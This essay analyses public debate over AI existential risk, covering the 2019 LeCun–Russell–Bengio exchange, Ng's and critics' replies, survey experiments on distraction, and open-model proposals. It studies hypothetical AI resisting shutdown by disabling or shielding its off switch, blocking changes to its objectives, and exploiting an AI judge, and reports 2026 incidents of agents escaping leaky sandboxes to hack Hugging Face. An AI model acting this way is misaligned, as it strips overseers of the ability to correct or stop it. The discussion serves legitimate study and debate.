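Zador and LeCun supported the second step with examples from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males compete for mates and often fight. Zador and LeCun suggested that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

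The first three steps are plausible, and they are a good answer to anyone who thinks a clever machine must become ambitious. The fourth does not follow from them, because it assumes that an AI would seek power only if it valued power for its own sake. An AI might instead seek power as a means to some other goal. Zador and LeCun did expect people to misuse AI by turning it into weapons, and they wrote in the essay that superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, though under human command.

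### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, and Stuart Russell, Bengio and others replied in the comments. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* dates the exchange to the end of September 2019. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces it.

Russell described a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. He called it "a simple mathematical observation" that the robot's best strategy is to press the button. To see why, suppose the coffee is worth 1, and the person will switch the robot off with probability p before it arrives. If the robot ignores the person, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it presses the button first, its expected reward is 1. In this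 simple case of instrumental convergence, pressing is better however small p is, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a wish to dominate.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they might retaliate. If the robot loses the fight with probability r, its expected reward from attacking falls to 1 − r, and it attacks only if r is smaller than p. LeCun objected that any designer would include a safeguard. If the designers subtract a penalty k for harming a person, the robot gets 1 − k by attacking, so a penalty of 1 makes the attack pointless. Both objections are correct, and they show how much Russell's conclusion depends on the details of his example.

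Zador then suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. This example somewhat supported Russell's argument, since the robot would harm nobody, incur no penalty and collect its full reward, but people could no longer stop it. Russell replied that this was another outcome he wanted to avoid. The designers would need a second penalty for shielding the switch, and more for any other workaround a clever machine might find. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said that there were too many such exceptions to write down.

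LeCun also argued that a robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would keep a way of adding new terms to its objective. He said a superintelligent machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built solely to neutralise it would "win every time", given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. The coffee argument holds for errands but not for an open-ended goal such as making as much money as possible, the example that had started the discussion. LeCun offered no evidence in the thread for his very strong claim about specialised machines.

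The essay argued that machines would have no reason to resist people. In the comments, LeCun argued instead that engineers would build in safeguards, just as carmakers fit brakes, because leaving them out would be "unbelievably stupid". This second argument is a prediction about engineers that can be tested against experience.

The first test was Facebook, which LeCun said had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that this proved his point, since clever people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun thought it unremarkable because the company had seen bad side effects and corrected them. It is reasonable to conclude both that competent engineers do choose bad objectives and that they can fix them while they remain in charge of the system.

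Bengio asked what would happen if a system became clever enough to foil attempts to set its objective. LeCun suggested using an equally powerful AI to set it, and compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, produces imitations and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased and that a generator trained against a fixed one ends up producing a single kind of output, so an AI judge is also a proxy that another AI can learn to exploit.

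### Where the exchange ended

Near the end LeCun listed some points on which he and Russell might agree. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives, must do so when bad effects appear, and should have an easy way to teach it better behaviour. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity whose objectives were bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable".

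This was a fair statement of the disagreement, but Russell's robot example already contained a possible reason for that "somehow". An agent has a reason to prevent any change that would make it do worse at its present goal, just as it has a reason to avoid being switched off. Bengio ended the exchange by writing that as agents become more powerful, they get better at exploiting flaws in their objectives and the flaws do more damage, so people have less time to react. He had earlier guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not.

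Russell had shown that an AI could have a reason to resist people without a drive to dominate, but not that real systems would act on it. LeCun noted that the AI systems of 2019 learned in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective, so they could not devise new strategies for reaching it. Other researchers have tried to prove general theorems about power-seeking, but the philosopher Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading ones face five challenges. When LeCun repeated the dominance argument in 2023, he again said that people could simply design submissive objectives, a claim Russell had disputed.

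### Ng's letter on extinction

About a week after the extinction statement appeared, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* that he respected Bengio and Hinton but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. The risks he recognised were bias, unfairness, inaccurate outputs, job losses and the concentration of power. He weighed these against AI's benefits for medicine, road safety, education and food prices.

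In the letter, Ng mostly wrote that he did not understand the argument, which was honest but is weak evidence against it. He also cited the computer scientist Chris Manning in saying that a large, quiet majority of AI researchers did not share the fear. This is a relevant reply to a document that relied on its signatories' authority, although people who build useful software have not necessarily studied the question. Finally, he endorsed Andreessen's observation that new technologies regularly cause moral panics. People once feared that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies.

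Ng's list of false alarms is a reason to be sceptical of the next one, but it includes only alarms that turned out to be false. Two months earlier, he had praised biologists for acting on a fear about recombinant DNA. He also acknowledged that, unlike the earlier panics, the fear of AI had the support of prominent scientists. He felt an "ethical responsibility" to keep an open mind, and promised to talk to people who took the risk seriously and report back.

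Ng soon grew more doubtful, and by the end of October he considered the talk of extinction vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). In December he told a US Senate forum that AI had about a one in 10 million chance of causing human extinction over a century, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026).

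That estimate is extraordinarily confident. The more sceptical numbers in the earlier example of Bengio's formula give 0.2 percent, which is 20,000 times higher, though the formula also covers catastrophes short of extinction. Ng expected AGI in 30 to 50 years, so the chance that nobody would build it within a century could not lower his estimate much. He would have needed to assume something like a one-in-a-thousand chance that anyone ever misdirects such a system, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the defences then fail badly enough to kill everyone. His arguments about servers and past panics may justify a low estimate, but hardly one that low.

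### Their views in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for Fortune on 1 October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The headline slightly misplaces the quotation. In the article, LeCun is not worried "at all" about extinction, and his "zero concerns" are about a recent series of incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, also reports that "zero concerns" referred to the incidents.

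LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, but their sandboxes, the closed-off environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right, and the explanation fits his view that engineers learn from small failures, but it is awkward given the 2019 exchange. Russell warned then of machines that do harm while pursuing the goals they are given, with no malice or ambition. LeCun answered that only very stupid people would build powerful machines without proper safeguards, and he was now describing leading AI companies that had done roughly that. He also called Dario Amodei "deluded" and accused believers in AI risk inside the labs of paranoia, but these remarks don't address the risk itself.

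Much of LeCun's reasoning is the same as in 2023. In April, he told an audience at Brown that AI systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they handle language well (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In May, Fortune (2026) quoted him saying that nothing about AI is "qualitatively different" from earlier technological revolutions, almost exactly what he had said in the talk with Ng.

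LeCun has made at least one significant concession. On 12 October he told reporters in Seoul that AI merely replays humanity's accumulated knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, according to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Those are big exceptions, because AI agents act on the world through software and much of AI research consists of writing it.

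LeCun also said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. In 2023 he had placed more hope in new designs that would be easier to control. Fine-tuning is a weaker safeguard for the open models he favours, because users can undo it. He added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule humanity. This answers Bengio's fear of a sudden jump, but not the possibility, which Hendrycks and colleagues also described, that people hand over control little by little.

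Ng's opinion of current AI has risen. In a November 2025 letter in his newsletter, The Batch (2025), he called it "amazingly intelligent", though he thought there would be work for people for decades. His New Year letter, in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), opened by asking whether AGI would arrive that year and proposed a test for it. The question does not show that he expected AGI that year, but it differs from describing AGI as a 50-year journey. He has also become less worried about jobs. In 2023 he listed job losses among AI's real risks and said they worried him more than they did Andreessen. In May 2026 he promised readers of The Batch (2026) that there would be "no AI jobpocalypse".

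His view on extinction has not changed, but he now treats the people who disagree differently. In his 2023 letter, he asked them to explain the risk to him. In a later letter, published in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he attributed their warnings to psychology and commercial interest. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, as Constantin reported. His case in April 2023 relied heavily on AGI being far away. If he now thinks it may be close, he has to rely more on his other arguments, about servers and good objectives.

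## The charge of hype that hides present harms

LeCun and Ng mostly argued that dangerous AI was a long way off. Other critics thought the two documents were themselves doing harm. They accused the signatories of exaggerating what AI could do and of drawing attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. The first accusation is about whether the documents are true, especially claim 1, while the second is about their effect on readers and could be right even if every word in them were true.

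### Kapoor and Narayanan on speculative and real harms

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied as soon as the pause letter became public. They published *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* in AI Snake Oil, their newsletter about inflated claims for AI. They agreed with the Future of Life Institute that misinformation, jobs and safety were three of the main risks, but argued that in each case the institute had picked a speculative version of the risk and ignored the version already hurting people.

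The pause letter asks whether machines should flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth". Kapoor and Narayanan answered that the hard part of disinformation is spreading it, not writing it. Open models good enough to write it had been around for a while, and nobody had seen a prominent campaign that used them. They worried more about ordinary users who trust a chatbot too much. The news site CNET, for example, had drafted 77 articles of financial advice with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them. Those errors are a present harm, but they are also untruth that a machine put into an information channel, so the letter's question covers them.

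On jobs, Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the Future of Life Institute had accepted OpenAI's claims about GPT-4's abilities. GPT-4 had done well on the bar exam and medical licensing exams, but tests designed for people are a poor guide to how useful a language model is at work. They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates the power of what it criticises. They saw the harm as a shift of power from workers to companies. Companies had built image generators from artists' work without paying or crediting the artists, and the workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. A pause would have helped neither group. Kapoor and Narayanan suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

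They were right about where the letter's evidence came from, but they offered none of their own that GPT-4 did badly at real work.

Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to computer security instead of loss of control. Users had already extracted confidential details from nearly every chatbot with cleverly worded prompts. As companies connected chatbots to other software, attackers might use them to steal personal data, shut down systems or spread worms across the internet, and none of this required a more capable model. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted "the need to think about the long-term impact of AI" but wrote, without giving figures, that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen" and taken resources from these problems. Narayanan seems to have had mixed views about the worries themselves. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reports him calling the letter's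 questions "nonsense", but quotes his tweet that they were "valid long-term concerns" which people had used to divert attention.

Kapoor and Narayanan also thought containment was poorly suited to AI, because language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons and many people knew how to build them. A compressed version of LLaMA, about four gigabytes and roughly as capable as GPT-3, ran on a 2020 laptop. This is a strong argument against trying to recall a model after its release, but a weaker one against the pause letter, because nobody could have trained a successor to GPT-4 on a laptop. Their answer was that new abilities and risks would come mainly from the thousands of applications that companies were building on existing models. They therefore wanted product-safety and consumer-protection rules suited to each use, such as search or medicine.

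### The authors of the paper that the letter cited first

The first work that the pause letter cites for its opening premise is a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. Emily Bender, a linguist, complained on Twitter that the institute had misused the paper, since the harms it describes "have never been about 'too powerful AI'", as Vice reported. Her complaint is fair, because a paper about the harms of present systems is poor support for a premise about systems with human-competitive intelligence, although the institute cited eleven other works.

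Gebru and colleagues listed three harms that they said the letter did not address:

- companies exploit workers and take other people's data to make products that profit a few;
- synthetic media spread, reproducing systems of oppression and polluting the supply of information;
- power collects in a few hands, which deepens inequality.

They overstated this somewhat, because the watermarks they had just endorsed are a remedy for the second harm. The Future of Life Institute had also called for liability, which could help some people harmed by AI. But it proposed nothing for underpaid data workers or artists, and it confirmed in its FAQ that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, found it ironic that the signatories wanted to halt GPT-4's successors while ignoring the many concerns about GPT-4.

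Gebru and colleagues blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the interests of people in the far future. They called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. Some of the institute's supporters may hold this view, but people can accept the letter's warning without being longtermists. Anyone who expects superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years, as Bengio did, has reason to fear for people who are already alive.

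They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to imagine a sentient being, to trust what it writes, and to blame the software for what its makers have done. This is a sensible warning about language, but it is a weaker reply to the argument about loss of control, which does not require sentience. OpenAI's boat-racing program, for example, pursued the wrong goal without being sentient.

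Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face told Reuters that the pause letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas" as settled, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Her colleague Sasha Luccioni, the company's climate lead, called the letter "essentially misdirection". Luccioni wanted laws on where and when companies may use language models, and more openness about the models' training data and abilities.

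Luccioni repeated the charge against the extinction statement two months later, in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*. Luccioni said it was misleading to put extinction from AI on the same level as climate change and pandemics, which were affecting millions of people "at this very moment", while the danger from AI was "very hypothetical". But the statement names pandemics and nuclear war, not climate change, and a full-scale nuclear war is hypothetical too. Governments make it a priority because it could happen, so a danger can be a priority even if it has not happened yet. Luccioni's objection works only if extinction from AI is much less likely than nuclear war. That is plausible, but Luccioni does not defend it in these remarks.

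Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Mozilla, asked why something had to be an "existential risk" to matter. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed harms that AI was already causing, including wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing and criminal justice. These harms are real, but they don't show whether AI might also do something worse.

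### Who among them argued for open models

Not all the people who made this objection wanted developers to release model weights. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, who joined Narayanan in replying to the extinction statement, clearly did. Kapoor and Narayanan came close to that position, warning that hype would lead companies to lock down their models further, which would make it harder for outside researchers to help fix security flaws.

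Luccioni and Mitchell worked for a company that hosts open models, but in these replies they asked for something narrower than open release. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major wanted companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. A company could do that and still keep its weights private, so the charge of distraction is not an argument for open models. Many people who made it would have accepted closed models from companies that disclosed more and paid for the harm they caused.

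### Is avoiding extinction urgent?

The most careful reply to the extinction statement appeared the same day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) conceded that the year's advances had perhaps made it more likely that some future AI would "go rogue and wipe out humanity", but denied that this made avoiding extinction from AI a global priority. They were therefore addressing claim 6 itself.

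Lazar and colleagues thought the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" implied an autonomous rogue agent. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would be far more likely to do whatever such an agent might do, and would do it much earlier. Defenders of the statement replied that the signatories already took malicious people seriously. The defenders had a good case, since Bengio had that month described deliberate misuse as the simplest route to catastrophe, and the statement's wording doesn't exclude it. Lazar and colleagues may well have been right that misuse will come first. But if a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone, that is also extinction from AI, so their prediction supports claim 6.

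A more general version of the argument is that AI endangers us only through human failings, which we should correct anyway, so there is little need to study scenarios in which AI takes over. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument premise by premise and raises several objections. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not neutral.) Some dangers might arise without anyone failing badly, for example when separate groups each publish a harmless result and the results are dangerous in combination. If that counts as a human failing, so does every accident, and the advice to correct human failings becomes too broad to act on. Finding out which failings matter most may also require studying the takeover scenarios.

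The argument from misuse is uncomfortable for open-model advocates, since a model that anyone can download helps more people who would misuse it. Lazar and colleagues, however, wrote that the greatest risks of technology had come from those who control it and use it to gain wealth and power, and they counted the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement among the people best placed to do so. Releasing weights weakens that group's control but also helps lone attackers, so whether the argument favours open models depends on which of the two one fears more.

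Lazar and colleagues next argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. In May 2023 the pandemic was continuing, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change had very likely begun. They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would require a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. If so, they argued, society should give more weight to the harms AI was already causing.

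Defenders of the statement answered that extinction is permanent, while people can recover from other harms, and that a hard problem can be urgent long before the danger arrives. But other harms might also be permanent, including the entrenched totalitarian regime that Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves warned about. Even if extinction is worse, how much effort it deserves also depends on how likely it is.

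The second half is much better. If dangerous AI is 20 years away and building the institutions to control it takes 15, work has to begin within five years. An essay in Time made the same point by comparison with climate policy, where people regularly plan over such periods and deal with air pollution and natural disasters at the same time as future warming. The suggestion that nobody could anticipate the necessary advance also does not help Lazar and colleagues much, because nobody could then be confident that it is far off.

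Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that the unknowns multiply the further ahead one forecasts, until planning around the forecast becomes impractical. This is a good reason to avoid detailed rules for machines that do not exist, but a weaker reason to avoid general preparation. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that would both reduce existing risks and prepare society for new ones, and they endorsed the precautionary principle.

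In their boldest argument, they questioned whether the signatories were sincere. They said that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should "immediately shut down their data centres" and hand everything over to governments. The researchers should stop trying to make such systems safe and call for their elimination. They argued that the matter was not urgent if the signatories did not believe this.

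The charge of hype overlooks that many signatories believed the danger was neither immediate nor remote. Someone who fears a disaster might also have a reason to keep building. Suppose there are two labs, one more careful than the other, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both continue. If only the careful lab quits, the other leads the field with fewer precautions, and the chance rises to 12 percent. If both stop, it falls almost to zero. The careful lab should therefore keep going and press for an agreement that binds both. Defenders of the statement called this a coordination problem and said that only governments and international bodies could solve it.

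The reasoning is valid, but it is suspiciously convenient, because every lab can tell itself that it is the careful one. It also gives a sincere executive a strong reason to support a halt that applies to everybody. The pause letter had proposed one two months earlier, but Hassabis had declined to sign it, and nobody from OpenAI had signed it when Vice covered the letter. So the reasoning rebuts the demand to shut down the data centres, but not the weaker criticism that executives who feared extinction should have campaigned for a collective stop. Some eventually did something similar. Altman, Amodei and Musk were all urging a slowdown by September 2026, according to Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026).

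### Did people worry less about present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ only in content.

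Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. If extinction talk distracts people, those who read about it should rate the immediate harms lower than the control group. The table gives the differences, and "significant" means that an effect remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

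| Effect of reading about existential risk | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

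The headlines raised people's worry about existential risk by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. With one exception, they did not make people less worried about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they made people slightly more worried about them. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051). The critics would have predicted this result, and it deserves some weight, but the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few striking results will turn up by chance.

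Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Talk of extinction seems to draw little public concern away from immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), approaching the question from the campaigner's side, similarly judged that messages about extinction had not mobilised the public in a lasting way, and that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health.

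These experiments leave much of the charge untested. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, while the critics were describing months of coverage. The control group had also lived through the publicity of 2023, so its answers cannot show what people would have thought without that publicity. And participants could rate every risk as more worrying, whereas a legislature with a full timetable cannot give every risk more attention. Hoes claimed only, in a University of Zurich statement, that the discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present problems.

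### Laws and money

The critics worried mostly about regulators, journalists and funders, and the evidence about these groups is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues found that politicians had continued to address present harms. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed the one bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. If lawmakers had been preoccupied with extinction, one would expect roughly the opposite.

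The best example in support of the charge is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with matters related to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues thought this natural for an international meeting, since climate summits also put global warming ahead of local air pollution. That defence is reasonable, but bias and surveillance cross borders too, so extinction risk seems to have taken up time at the summit that might have gone to them.

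Funding for groups focused on present harms did not obviously fall. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and another $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. However, foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so these awards provide little evidence about slower changes.

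Swoboda and colleagues also cite Grunewald's (2023) finding that search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. All such figures are limited as evidence because ChatGPT raised interest in everything to do with AI. Work on present harms grew, but it might have grown faster without the two documents, and nobody has a good way of measuring that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, takes much the same view. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

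The critics have not shown that attention was diverted, and the limited evidence mildly suggests that it was not. In March 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan stated as fact that resources were being diverted, but it was too early for them or their opponents to have good grounds for confidence either way.

### Diverting attention by accident or on purpose

Several of these critics also alleged that the distraction was deliberate. Luccioni saw the extinction statement as a way for companies like OpenAI to "control the narrative", and Bender told Vice that it looked like "a media stunt". Hoes and Gilardi's results do not rule out bad motives, because a company could try to distract the public and fail. Proof of bad motives would not show that the public had stopped caring about bias. Sincere scientists could also crowd out other people's concerns without meaning to. Swoboda and colleagues doubted that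 distraction would even be a sensible plan, because a company that frightens the public invites more regulation.

Writing in The Intercept in September 2026, Lennard separated the two questions more clearly than most critics had in 2023. Lennard argued that, whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and support for banning AI from classrooms were growing across the political spectrum. But that opposition had grown during more than three years of prominent extinction warnings, so the warnings were not very effective as a distraction.

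### How the critics have diverged

The people who made this charge together in 2023 no longer agree about AI. Bender's view has hardly changed. Bender (2026) maintains in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term was marketing from the start and does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) reject even the middle position of people who recognise the harms but want to use the systems responsibly. Others on the political left have lost patience with this approach. Kagan-Kans (2026) complains in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left has persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once, and has ceded a very important debate to the right.

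Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI has changed considerably since 2023, when they dismissed "fever dreams about AGI". In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which called advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology". They expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, an assumption behind many forecasts of explosive progress.

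They still disagree with the signatories about what follows. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and they think some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption when they treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe. But they are nearly as critical of people who defend existing institutions against any disruption, citing the resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

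This argument is better than the one they made in 2023 because it no longer depends on AI being weak or on its critics' fears being fanciful. It also keeps the part of the 2023 essay that matters most for open models. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want society to rely on aligning every model or keeping models out of the wrong hands. They would put much more effort into resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

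## Openness offered in place of a pause or licences

The idea of preparing society for powerful AI that anyone can obtain is older than Kapoor and colleagues' 2026 essay. Some open-model advocates answered the 2023 documents with plans of their own. LAION, a German non-profit, published the first on 29 March, the day the press reported the pause letter. These advocates mostly accepted that advanced AI could do serious harm, unlike critics who thought the danger imaginary or distant, but they thought a pause or licensing would make that harm more likely.

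### A public laboratory for open models

In *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) called on the European Union, the United States, Britain and other willing countries to jointly build a supercomputing centre modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva funded by its member states. Elected institutions would oversee the centre, which would have at least 100,000 accelerators (specialised chips for training AI models). Its staff would work on models like GPT-4 and publish them, and outside researchers could also inspect the training data.

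This was a very large request. LAION's scientific director, Jenia Jitsev, worked at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, whose JUWELS machine was one of the biggest in Europe and had about 4,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to Hahn's *Open-source AI*. An A100 running at 40 percent of its top speed does roughly 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, JUWELS would have needed about 15 months for the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that the Future of Life Institute attributed to GPT-4's training. A centre with 100,000 such chips would have needed less than three weeks, so it could soon have trained models with far more computation than GPT-4.

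LAION also wanted the centre to have safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, where leading experts would do high-risk work and design countermeasures. This fits awkwardly with LAION's plan to publish its models and safety research, because biology laboratories keep dangerous viruses contained. LAION gave no rule for handling a model that turned out to be too dangerous to publish.

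LAION called slowing down "understandable but untenable". It argued that companies and states would keep making advances "in the dark" while public researchers lost the ability to examine the safety of the most advanced systems. Its petition on openPetition, *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), was harsher, calling the slowdown "misguided" and warning that it might favour malicious groups.

A pause might well have encouraged secrecy, because a lab that broke a public promise would have had to hide its work. But OpenAI had already withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training data when no pause was in force. The pause would also have taken little directly from public researchers, who were in no position to train a model beyond GPT-4 and would have kept every open model they had. They would have fallen further behind only if a lab broke the pause.

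Governments could also have accepted both the pause and the centre, since the pause was to last six months and the centre would have taken years to build. The main disagreement was therefore over releasing model weights. Bengio had also suggested institutions like CERN, but he wanted them to guard the weights of dangerous models, while LAION wanted its centre to release weights publicly.

LAION's founders had a reason for wanting release that did not depend on the pause. Co-founder Christoph Schuhmann told Hahn that it would be risky for humanity to depend on a few companies' opaque systems, which the companies could alter without telling anyone. Open Future concluded in *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) that governments should build AI in the public interest as well as regulate companies. The philosopher Armin Grunwald argued that the real loss of control was the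 concentration of power in a few companies, because algorithms have no instinct for power. That is a serious political worry, but it uses "loss of control" in a different sense and does not answer Russell's argument about wrongly specified goals.

The petition's supporters included Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, and David Ha, head of strategy at Stability AI, whose chief executive had signed the pause letter. The petition received 3,627 signatures, about a ninth as many as the pause letter. According to openPetition, the organisers did not submit it.

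### Who would enforce a pause?

In his talk with LeCun, Ng said that a voluntary pause would fail because labs and countries were competing too hard to slow down on request, and that a law forcing them to slow down would be even worse. Ng (2023), in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, added that a pause would delay valuable innovations and do little good, since six months would hardly matter over decades.

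On the last point, if AGI is 50 years away, a six-month delay is about 1 percent of that time, so it would do little for safety but also little damage to progress. Many of the applications Ng praised ran on existing models, which the pause would not have affected. His first point is stronger, because each lab would have had to trust the others to stop.

The Future of Life Institute answered that only a few companies could train a model larger than GPT-4, and that a computation threshold could determine which training runs had to stop. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives reasons to think this could work. The computing power needed for frontier training is enormous and has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and development on that scale is detectable.

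This makes verification possible in principle. But in March 2023 no international inspectorate existed, and neither the pause letter nor the institute's FAQ explained who would do the checking. The institute's policy brief proposed some of the necessary institutions three weeks later, but creating them would probably have taken longer than the pause. The problem remained in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of AI companies were still asking the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI development, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

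The institute's precedent was the halt in recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar conference of 1975. That halt showed that scientists can stop voluntarily while they work out safety rules. However, the scientists who stopped were mostly academics, under much less commercial pressure than OpenAI or Google.

Other critics asked what China would do. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) quotes the investor Daniel Petre, who saw "no way" that the Chinese or the Russians would stop. The institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up. This reply was plausible for a pause of exactly six months, but the letter called for "at least" six. The objection about China is an odd one for supporters of open release to rely on, since people in China can get a published model as soon as anyone else can.

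Hassabis, who signed the extinction statement, made some of the best objections to the pause. According to Mallaby, he asked who would have stopped apart from the signatories, and who would have monitored them. He also feared that a moratorium could make the eventual race worse. In his example, AI development stops for ten years while chips and data centres keep improving. When the moratorium ends, a programming prodigy in a garage has the computing power of a data centre, and the race is among strangers instead of a few companies whose leaders know one another.

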